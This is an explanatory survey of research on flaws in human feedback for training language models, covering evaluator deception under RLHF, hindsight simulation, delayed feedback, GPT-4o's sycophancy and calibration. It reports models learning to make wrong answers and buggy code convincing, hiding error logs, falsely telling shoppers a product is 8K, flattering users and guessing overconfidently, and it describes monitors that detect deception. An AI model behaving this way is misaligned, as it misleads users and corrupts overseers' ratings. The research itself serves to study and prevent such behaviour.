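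The test conditions also favored the learner, because the rater was simulated and the learner received the rater's exact belief and exact choice probabilities. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed belief cause at most small errors in the learned return, but only when there is no ambiguity. A later theoretical paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), acknowledges that nobody can realistically model a person's beliefs precisely, since we can't even list the features the person pays attention to.

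### Does this happen with real people?

The best-known experiment is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which compared how well people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. The models it used are now very old. In one task, Llama-2-7B answered questions from QuALITY about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, Deepseek-Coder-7B attempted programming problems from APPS.

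The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each question, and 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes for each program. The readers could consult the passage, the students could run the program on their own tests, and both groups earned more for correct judgements. But at 250 words a minute, the readers could read only about a fifth of a typical passage in three minutes, so in practice they saw only part of the evidence.

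Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the QuALITY task. One imitated people's judgements of answers to this kind of question, and the other was based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded the model if its program passed the problem's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Training | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | All judgements that were wrong | Rise in approval, points |
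|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 |
| QuALITY, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 |
| APPS | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 |

People approved more of the answers, but the share of correct answers hardly rose. The rises usually quoted, 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS, are in percentage points and come from the first column of numbers. Wen and colleagues calculated that column only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions the model could answer don't affect it.

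Less effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the result. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote.

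### Could the reward model have known the right answer?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code behind the experiment and found that the QuALITY reward models were given the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. Without the passage, a reward model can't determine whether an argument about it is right, so it can only score how convincing the argument sounds.

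The policy's copy of the passage was also cut off, so early that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, according to GPT-4o. In the critics' rerun, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. On APPS, roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut off. Programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which may itself have encouraged dense code.

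Chandna and colleagues then repeated the QuALITY training with the general reward model and gave both models the whole story. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had ended at about 50% in the original set-up. When they kept the other changes but withheld the full story, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain.

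Wen's team told the critics that it had left the information out intentionally, because people under time pressure can't check long documents either. This fairly describes many raters, but the published paper didn't mention the choice and presented its method as standard RLHF. The evaluators in the human study were also given the passage, so the reward model received less information than the people it stood in for.

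The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people when the reward signal can't distinguish them from right ones. It isn't good evidence of how often this happens when developers take ordinary care to supply the relevant documents.

The criticism is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. When they removed the story again, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, and they count this as the end of reward hacking. But a model whose accuracy stays close to chance could still have learned to argue more persuasively, and only human evaluators could show whether it had. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback.

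The APPS result is less affected, because most of the problem descriptions were complete. The two-test reward was weak by design, but it matched evaluators' judgements about as well as evaluators agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). When Wen and colleagues trained on the correct answers instead, the models got more questions right, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

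### What raters believe about the agent

Besides beliefs about what has already happened, raters may have beliefs about what the agent can do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. In the clip the rater sees, the car drives the cliff road perfectly. The rater should prefer that road if they expect the car to drive that well every time, but should prefer the inland road if they expect it to swerve now and then.

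In this model, the rater scores each action by its advantage under the policy they expect the agent to follow. The total advantage of each clip then goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose the car gains 1 if it stays on the cliff road and loses 1 if it swerves off, while the inland road gives 0. If the trained car will swerve off 60% of the time, the cliff road is worth −0.2. A rater who expects it to swerve off only 10% of the time values the cliff road at +0.8 and teaches the car to take it.

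The ideal belief is therefore an accurate estimate of how well the agent will perform after training, which may be far from perfect. Dandekar and colleagues bound the cost of a wrong estimate. If the rater misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ, then

return lost ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight on each step's reward relative to the previous step's. With γ at 0.9, an error of 0.5 can cost up to 5, because the agent may face the same situation again and again. If it rarely faces that situation, the cost is much smaller.

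The proof assumes that raters compare single steps and always choose the action they value more, and that the agent follows every preference exactly. It also treats each situation separately, but changing a neural network's behaviour in one situation affects its behaviour in others. Dandekar and colleagues extend the bound to many errors by using only the largest δ. Their extension looks too optimistic by up to a factor of two, because a rater can overrate one action by δ and underrate the alternative by the same amount.

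Another experiment used simulated raters to train agents in a small grid with cliffs. Each agent moved at random a fixed share of the time, and the rater assumed a share, correctly or incorrectly. The correct assumption produced the best agent at three of the four noise levels. When the agent made no random moves, its average return was 7.92 if the rater assumed none and 3.49 if the rater assumed 10%. The exception was the 10% level, where the average return was 1.47 if the rater assumed 10% and 3.11 if the rater assumed none.

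Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real raters think this way by recruiting 259 people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, each with one faster drive and one more cautious one. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people.

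People who saw the crash chose the cautious drive more often than people who saw safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who saw the crash would be more cautious about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

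The study supports the idea that raters' judgements of an agent depend partly on what they have seen it do before. It can't fully separate beliefs about this particular car from the general increase in caution that a crash video might cause in anyone. But participants also described the skills the car needed to learn, and GPT-4 scored the answers from those who had seen the crash as less favourable to the car.

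Dandekar and colleagues recommend that developers tell raters about an agent's known limits and regularly show them clips of what its current version does. The clips should be a representative sample, because showing only the successes would manipulate the raters.

This advice also helps when raters are missing information. A rater who knows that an agent often suppresses errors will read an empty log differently. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs would equal J if raters knew exactly which policy had produced each record and reasoned perfectly. But training keeps changing the policy, so raters would need new information for each version.

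### What would help raters?

The most direct remedy is to show the rater or the reward model more of the evidence. Chandna and colleagues' result with the full story is encouraging, but they also gave the story to the policy, so the experiment doesn't show how much a better-informed judge would help on its own.

Extra time and tools help only if raters use them to find what is missing. Wen and colleagues' programmers had both, yet still often accepted the trained model's wrong programs as correct. Wen and colleagues list other kinds of assistance, including model-written critiques, automatically generated tests and debates between models, but point out that researchers had rarely tested these on errors that are hard to spot, which matter most here.

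A monitor that reads everything could do the checking for the rater. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, train a monitor model alongside the agent, so that the agent can't simply learn to evade a fixed one. The monitor reads the full history and either describes a deception or reports that there was none. A separate language model, the verifier, checks the claim against the history. The monitor earns c for exposing a real deception, nothing for correctly reporting that there was none, and −c for any wrong report. The agent's reward is

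reward from what the evaluator saw − λ × verifier's score

where λ sets the size of the penalty. In the trusting CUDA case, a penalty above 2 for each hidden failure would bring the learned average for suppressing errors below the 3.5 for normal logging.

Li and colleagues prove that the agent doesn't deceive when it and the monitor each respond as well as they can to this scheme. The result requires a large enough penalty and a verifier whose average error is always less than c/2, which ensures that a correct report still earns more than a wrong one.

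The scheme deals with deceptive inflation but not with overjustification. In the suspicious CUDA case, stopping is honest, so the verifier's score is zero. The rater's undeserved −4.4 stays, and the visible attempt still looks better. To fix this, the monitor would also have to correct ratings that are too low.

In role-playing tasks, the method reduced deception by 26.0% more than the strongest alternative. Success without deception was 15.3% higher in web search tasks and 39.8% higher in online shopping tasks. The gains persisted when the monitor was weaker than the agent. However, the agents were small models with 4 to 8 billion weights, and no human raters took part. The monitor also needs a complete record of what the agent did. In the installation example, such a record would be enough because it would contain the command that suppressed the errors, even though the errors were never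 logged.

Raters could also ask the agent what it did. Lang and colleagues note that this requires a reliable way to extract what a model has represented about the world and translate it into terms people understand, which remains unsolved. Without such a method, training can make the agent's answers convincing even when they are false.

Finally, Lang and colleagues, citing Mallen and Belrose, suggest that developers could combine many cheap ratings based on partial records with a few expensive ones based on full records, but they don't test this. Their examples show why a few could be enough. Raters who see only the log can't distinguish a silenced CUDA failure from a decision to stop, so their choices between the two will split evenly however many the developer collects. With the full history, a rater knows that the returns are −5 and 1, and under the Bradley–Terry formula will pick the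 better one 99.8% of the time. Full-record ratings would also show that the returns of 111 and −89 are false, because raters would split evenly between a silenced success and an open one.

The developer would have to keep the two kinds of rating separate, though. Suppose raters compare a hidden failure with stopping, and the data contains 20 log-only comparisons for every full-view one. If the reward model pools them, stopping wins only about 52% of the time and the learned gap is about 0.1, when the true gap is 6. The developer therefore needs to give full-view ratings extra weight on pairs whose two options look the same in the partial record. Finding those pairs requires knowing what the record leaves out.

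## What changes when feedback is given later?

A rater who sees everything a model did may still have to judge it before the outcome is known. Suppose a chatbot suggests a train route that leaves eight minutes to change trains. If the user rates the answer immediately but the rating takes a month to reach the developer, the delay slows learning but doesn't change the rating. If the user waits until after the journey to rate it, the rating may be different, because the user now knows whether eight minutes was enough.

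Feedback that arrives late slows learning, and when someone is training an agent live, the delay can also make it unclear which action they were responding to. A judgement made before the outcome can teach the model the wrong thing, even if it arrives quickly. Waiting for the outcome helps with this but worsens the problems caused by delay.

### Which action was the praise for?

A live trainer needs a moment to react, and by then a fast agent has already done something else. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presents TAMER, an algorithm that learns to predict how much feedback each action will receive. To handle the delay, TAMER divides each response among the agent's recent actions, which is called *credit assignment*. Each action's share is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it, given how long people usually take to respond.

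Suppose a trainer's reaction time is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and the agent takes a new action every 0.3 seconds. The trainer presses the reward key just as the agent finishes a jump.

| Action | Time before the key press | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0–0.3 seconds | 17% |
| Step left | 0.3–0.6 seconds | 50% |
| Step right | 0.6–0.9 seconds | 33% |
| Wait | 0.9–1.2 seconds | 0% |

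The step left gets half the credit because half of the possible reaction times fall within it. A learner that gave all the credit to the latest action would reward the jump, which the trainer probably didn't mean to praise. Each division of credit is only a guess, but the estimate improves with repetition. If the trainer keeps praising steps to the left, those steps will keep getting a large share, while the actions that share the rest will vary. If the agent always performs the same actions in the same order, the learner can use only the timing to tell which one was praised.

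In language model training, a delay usually doesn't make it unclear which answer a rating refers to, because the developer stores the two together. A rating that arrives a week late still applies to the right answer.

Knox, Stone and Breazeal argue that a person judging an action already takes its long-term effects into account, so feedback in TAMER is delayed only by the time the trainer needs to make and communicate that judgement. TAMER therefore chooses the action it predicts will earn the most immediate feedback, and ignores what might follow. If the trainer has misjudged the consequences, no later reward will correct the mistake.

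### What waiting costs

Theorists usually study delay in *bandit* problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among the same options and sees a loss for each choice. The learner in an ordinary bandit has to estimate each option's loss separately. In a *linear* bandit, n features describe each option and the loss depends on a weighted sum of them, so feedback on one option also helps to estimate the others.

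Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, show that if the delay has nothing to do with the loss, regret in a linear bandit with K options and T rounds grows no faster than

√(nT log(KT)) + longest average delay of any option

up to a constant factor. The first term is the usual cost of learning. Quadrupling the number of rounds roughly doubles it but leaves the delay term unchanged. The learner pays for the delay mostly at the start, when it has to choose without feedback. After that, feedback arrives steadily, only late. An earlier bound had multiplied the delay by n^(3/2), or 1,000 for 100 features, and the new result shows that this factor was unnecessary.

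Delays are harder to handle when they depend on the loss. Suppose unhappy customers complain within a day, while happy ones answer a survey a week later. For the first week, the available feedback makes every option look bad. In a linear bandit, this distorts the estimates of the feature weights that all the options share. The table gives the extra regret for each kind of delay, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

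| Delay | Ordinary bandit | Linear bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the loss | Longest average delay | Longest average delay |
| Related to the loss | Longest average delay | √n × longest average delay |
| Proportional to the loss | Average delay of the best option | Longest possible delay |

With 100 features, delays that depend on the loss can therefore harm a linear learner's performance ten times as much as delays that don't. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this extra harm in the worst case. The last row covers problems such as choosing a network route, where the travel time is both the loss and the delay before the learner sees it.

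RLHF uses comparisons instead of numerical losses, and some comparisons never arrive. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that shows people two options at a time and waits up to M rounds for each answer. The paper assumes the learner knows the probability ρ that an answer arrives in time. Its algorithm counts a missing answer as "the first option didn't win" and corrects for this by giving each recorded win a weight of 1/ρ. If 70% of people prefer the first option and 80% of answers arrive in time, the first option has a recorded win in 56% of comparisons. Multiplying by 1/0.8 restores the 70%.

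In the linear version, the regret bound is proportional to M/ρ, so delay multiplies the bound instead of adding to it. This is only an upper limit, and a better algorithm might achieve lower regret.

The learner could also avoid the problem without this correction by leaving out missing answers, since A would still win 70% of those that arrive. Missing answers are more harmful when people's preferences affect whether they reply. Suppose 90% of people who prefer A answer in time, but only 60% of those who prefer B do. A then wins 78% of the answers received. Since 81% of all answers arrive, dividing A's recorded wins by 0.81 also gives 78%. A single value of ρ can't correct this error, so the learner would need a separate arrival rate for each preference.

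### Using early signs of a late outcome

A single delay matters little over a long run, but new options may keep appearing, each with its own delay. Spotify wanted to recommend podcasts that people would keep listening to over the next 60 days. For a newly released podcast, it had no such data for the first two months.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) uses each day's listening as partial evidence about a podcast's 60-day total. A statistical model first learns from older podcasts how listening on one day relates to listening on later days. It then predicts the total for a new podcast and updates the prediction and its uncertainty as each day's data comes in. The predictions were fairly accurate after ten days.

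In simulations with real listening data, this method did almost as well as an imaginary learner that saw all 60 days at once. A learner that waited for the full outcome did much worse in the first two months. One that aimed only to get listeners back on the second day learned quickly but kept choosing the wrong podcasts. Without the history of older podcasts, the method did no better than the learner that waited.

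Spotify then ran a two-month trial involving hundreds of millions of users. The control version waited for 60-day data and gave new podcasts a standard score in the meantime. With the new method, each appearance of a recently released podcast on a user's screen led to over 50% more listening in the next 60 days. Across all podcasts on the shelf, listening time rose by over 10%. Slightly fewer recommendations led someone to try a podcast, so a developer who had looked only at that early measure would have rejected the change.

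The method's target is still the 60-day outcome, and it uses early signals only to the extent that past data shows they predict that outcome. RLHF developers rarely have such data, because they don't usually know what happened to people who followed a model's advice.

### Rating after a simulated outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose to simulate the missing outcomes. The name stands for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. In their main experiment, a chatbot advises customers of an online shop, and another language model plays the customer:

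1. The customer needs a particular feature, such as a TV with 8K resolution, and asks about three products. Only the chatbot can see the full list of features.
2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves without buying.
3. A simulator reveals the consequence, for instance that the TV isn't 8K.
4. The customer compares the service with that of a second shop and says which was better. The chatbot trains on these preferences.

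In their model, ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step, so the customer judges the advice by what they expect to happen, and the chatbot has shaped that expectation. In one example, the chatbot had listings for two 8K televisions, at $1,860 and $1,438, and a third television at $1,010 whose resolution wasn't listed. After training on immediate feedback, it told the customer that the cheapest one was 8K. Until the TV arrives, a customer who believes this will be happier than one who has to pay $1,438.

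Liang and colleagues define the *foresight value* of a conversation as the customer's average benefit over the outcomes the customer expects. The *hindsight value* is the customer's average benefit over the outcomes the simulator predicts. The simulator predicts how a product will turn out without using the conversation, so describing the product more favourably doesn't improve the predicted outcome. The chatbot can affect the hindsight value only by changing what the customer buys.

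Under *partial hindsight*, the customer learns only how their own choice turned out. Under *oracle hindsight*, they learn everything about the outcome, including how the alternatives compare. Partial hindsight is closer to real life, but it allows a different kind of misleading advice. One chatbot trained this way told a customer that only a $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, although a $770 one had them too. The customer got what they needed and couldn't tell they had overpaid.

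### How much did hindsight help?

*Utility* measures the customer's true benefit on a scale from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the $950 dishwasher scores 0.81.

Each task had 10,000 training comparisons, collected from simulated customers. Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and also served as the simulator. The table gives results for a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B. PPO is a standard algorithm for training against a reward model.

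| Training | Average satisfaction, −1 to 1 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed, yet satisfaction was close to the maximum. With partial hindsight, following the advice was slightly better than buying nothing. When Llama-3-8B recommended restaurants and online courses, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility in both domains.

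The researchers then recruited 200 people through Prolific and gave each a shopping task with one of two Llama-3-8B chatbots, both trained with DPO on simulated feedback. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone gave a second rating. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on partial hindsight |
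|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The differences in the last three rows are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001 for each). The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The first ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback also had no significant correlation with utility.

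Training on shopping advice had some effect on other tasks. On TrustLLM, a set of tests for trustworthiness, the average score for avoiding made-up information was 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise made-up information. Hindsight training slightly raised the scores for answers to questions (from 0.57 to 0.58), dialogue (0.58 to 0.62) and summaries (0.58 to 0.60), while immediate feedback lowered them to 0.50, 0.57 and 0.51.

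### When would hindsight fail?

The shop is an easy case for a simulator because a TV's resolution was already fixed when the customer first rated the service, and it was usually in the product list. The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from hindsight and how much from telling raters a fact the chatbot had hidden. A product expert who checked the chatbot's claims could have given the same feedback without a simulation. A harder test would use outcomes that nobody can look up, such as whether an online course helps someone find a job.

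For outcomes like that, the simulator's accuracy matters more. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's mistakes give the chatbot no reason to deceive, because they don't depend on what the chatbot says. This rules out one kind of manipulation, but the chatbot still influences which product the customer buys. Suppose course A is really worth 0.6 and course B 0.2, but the simulator estimates 0.5 and 0.7. Customers who take B will appear to do better, so training will teach the chatbot to recommend B, the worse course, though it may still describe both honestly.

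Utility under PPO fell from 0.18 to 0.12 when the chatbot's own base model, Llama-2-7B, replaced the larger simulator. That result is encouraging, but both simulators were given the same simple task. A chatbot and a simulator built from the same model may also make the same errors about the world, which hindsight from that simulator wouldn't expose.

The simulated customer must also behave like a real one. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of 10 shopping scenarios. The model's preferred shop matched the majority's choice in all 10, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Because the check used only ten scenarios, all with clear requirements, it provides little evidence about more personal decisions.

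Hindsight also helps only if the important consequences appear within the simulated period. If a rater sees N steps into the future, the value of what comes later can differ between two courses of action by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the total can't exceed 10, and after 50 steps the unseen part is worth at most 0.05. With γ at 0.99, the total can reach 100, and 50 steps can leave up to 60 of it unseen. Liang and colleagues use this bound to show that, with enough steps, ratings come as close as one likes to those of a person who sees everything. The argument assumes that what the rater sees is accurate.

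Simulating outcomes over only a short period can make ratings worse. For example, an exercise programme may leave someone sore for a week but relieve their back pain after three months. A physiotherapist would recommend it without seeing any outcome, but a rater who sees only the first week might reject it.

Feedback given after the outcome also depends on luck. If nine in ten travellers catch a connection with eight minutes to change, the tenth, who misses it, will rate the advice badly even though it may have been the best available. A single real outcome is therefore a noisy measure of the advice, whereas a simulator can repeat the journey many times and show the rater how often the change works.

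### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

In a second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, which probably amplified the effect. OpenAI therefore doesn't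 blame the ratings alone, and it published no experiment separating their effect from that of the other changes.

The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI reports that its offline tests looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the model, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. A user may well approve of such an answer at the time, and any harm would come later, after the user had acted on it.

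### Learning from the rest of the conversation

A user's later messages often contain feedback on the model's earlier answers. If a user replies "no, the other one", the model's previous answer was probably wrong. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) had a model collect such clues from its past conversations and train on them.

The study used a game in which a person and a model see the same ten abstract shapes in a different order. The person describes three to five of them, and the model has to select exactly those within 20 turns. After each round of games, the original version of the model read what the person had written after each selection and labelled it as positive or negative feedback. The most successful version of the training then used the selections whose feedback was labelled positive. Nobody gave the model the right answers or asked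 the people playing for ratings.

Over six rounds, the share of games won rose from 31% to 82%. Players getting better at explaining can't account for the whole rise, because the starting model won only 33% of games when the researchers brought it back in the last round. Pairs of people won every game. Adding the negative labels made the results worse, perhaps because a correction rules out one selection without identifying the right one.

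The labelling instructions told the model to count a selection as positive if the person simply moved on to the next stage. This works in the game because the player can see which shapes the model has selected and needs all of them to be right, so moving on usually means that the selection was correct. Human annotators judged that over 90% of the selections labelled positive had received positive or neutral feedback.

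In an ordinary chat, users may also move on because they have given up, or because they believe a wrong answer. Suppose players move on after 90% of correct selections and 10% of wrong ones. If half of all selections are correct, moving on raises the chance that the last one was correct to 90%. Now suppose chatbot users move on after 80% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. The chance rises to only 62%. Training on this signal could lower it further, since a more convincing wrong answer makes users more likely to move on. (As with a trainer's silence, the inference depends on what the person could see.)

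Chen and colleagues also leave out the last selection in each game, because nothing follows it. In a chat, a method that needs a later message can't learn from the last answer, even though that answer might have solved the problem or made the user leave.

The opposite rule, which treats a continued conversation as a good sign, also has problems. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot, to predict how people would respond to a message. They had the chatbot write 20 candidate replies and choose the one with the best predicted response. The table compares the ordinary chatbot with three versions that each define "best" differently.

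| What the chatbot aimed for | Lead over the ordinary chatbot in human comparisons | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply from the user | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Aiming for any reply made the chatbot more provocative but didn't make people like its messages more. Aiming for joyful replies did better on all three measures. But a joyful reply is still immediate approval, and the chatbot in the shopping experiment got immediate approval by giving false information.

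Developers can check what these signals mean by asking users in a random sample of conversations, perhaps a week later, whether the answer worked. They could then compare the replies with how each conversation continued. This would show roughly how often people move on after good and bad answers, much as Spotify's older podcasts showed which early listening patterns lasted. Developers would have to repeat the check after each round of training, because a model that has learned to make users move on may have changed how moving on relates to the quality of the answer.

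## Does training on feedback teach a model how often it is right?

A developer can estimate how often the model is right by asking users a week later whether an answer worked, but the model never receives that estimate. Training could still leave it more confident in answers that tend to be right than in those that tend to be wrong. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

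### What counts as a model's confidence?

A researcher can gauge a model's confidence on a multiple-choice question from the probabilities it assigns to the letters A to D as its next token. The researcher can also ask the model how confident it is and record the number or phrase it writes. Whether the model hedges or declines to answer (*abstains*) gives further clues. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn that these signals can disagree. A model may have well-calibrated token probabilities but badly calibrated statements, or the reverse. Most users see only the text, so the statements and abstentions matter more to them.

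The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). It groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The table shows the calculation for an invented model that has answered 100 questions.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
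| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.17, so the model's confidence is off by 17 percentage points on average. Every gap here is due to overconfidence, so the ECE equals the average confidence (81%) minus the overall accuracy (64%).

A model can have a low ECE without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If this model had stated 64% every time, its ECE would have been zero. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a model that always states the same number and 1 for a model that separates the two perfectly. The *Brier score* reflects both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference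 between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues attribute such guesses to how answers are scored. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. Even a random date, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know".

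Kalai and colleagues aim this argument mainly at benchmarks. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that expresses uncertainty, and developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because a few extra tests for made-up facts wouldn't outweigh the existing ones. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

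*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains that the same arithmetic applies to training rewards. A right-or-wrong reward treats a lucky guess like a well-founded answer and an abstention like a mistake. If a model attempts a problem 16 times and gets it right 12 times, the scores are good evidence that its accuracy on that problem is about 75%. But the model gets no reward for reporting 75%, so training doesn't reinforce doing so.

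A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs k points and abstaining still scores 0, answering pays when

p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k/(1 + k)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%. To set the threshold at t, the developer makes the penalty t/(1 − t). A model that is right 70% of the time averages 0.4 points per answer when the penalty is 1 and −2 points when it is 9, so it should answer in the first case and abstain in the second.

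OpenAI's research summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that made-up answers aren't inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. But to abstain at the right times, a model needs a reasonable estimate of p, the probability that its answer is right. Penalizing wrong answers encourages the model to develop that estimate but doesn't guarantee that it will. A single fixed penalty also rewards the model only for correctly judging whether p is above or below one threshold.

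### When raters prefer confident wording

Raters' preferences, like right-or-wrong scoring, can push a model toward overconfidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this preference. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) as finding that reward models often favour high-confidence answers whether or not they are correct. A policy trained against such a reward model learns to be overconfident.

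Whether confident wording pays depends on how many mistakes raters catch. Suppose it gains 1 point when the answer seems right and loses 1 point when the rater spots a mistake. If raters catch a share d of the mistakes, the average gain is

1 − 2d(1 − p)

If raters catch every mistake, confident wording raises the expected reward only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, which would teach the model something useful about when to hedge. If they catch only half of the mistakes, confident wording raises the expected reward however unlikely the answer is to be right. The hurried readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted well over half of the wrong answers written after RLHF.

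In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with an extreme version of this reward, which favored agreeing with planted wrong answers and using words that express certainty. On 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.103. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.38), so the result doesn't show the collapse named in the title. But Sahoo measured the probabilities of the four answer letters, while the reward acted on the wording of written answers, so the test could have missed a change in stated confidence.

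### How well calibrated are recent models?

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is the best-known early evidence that RLHF can damage calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine more recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they say they may have missed isolated cases.

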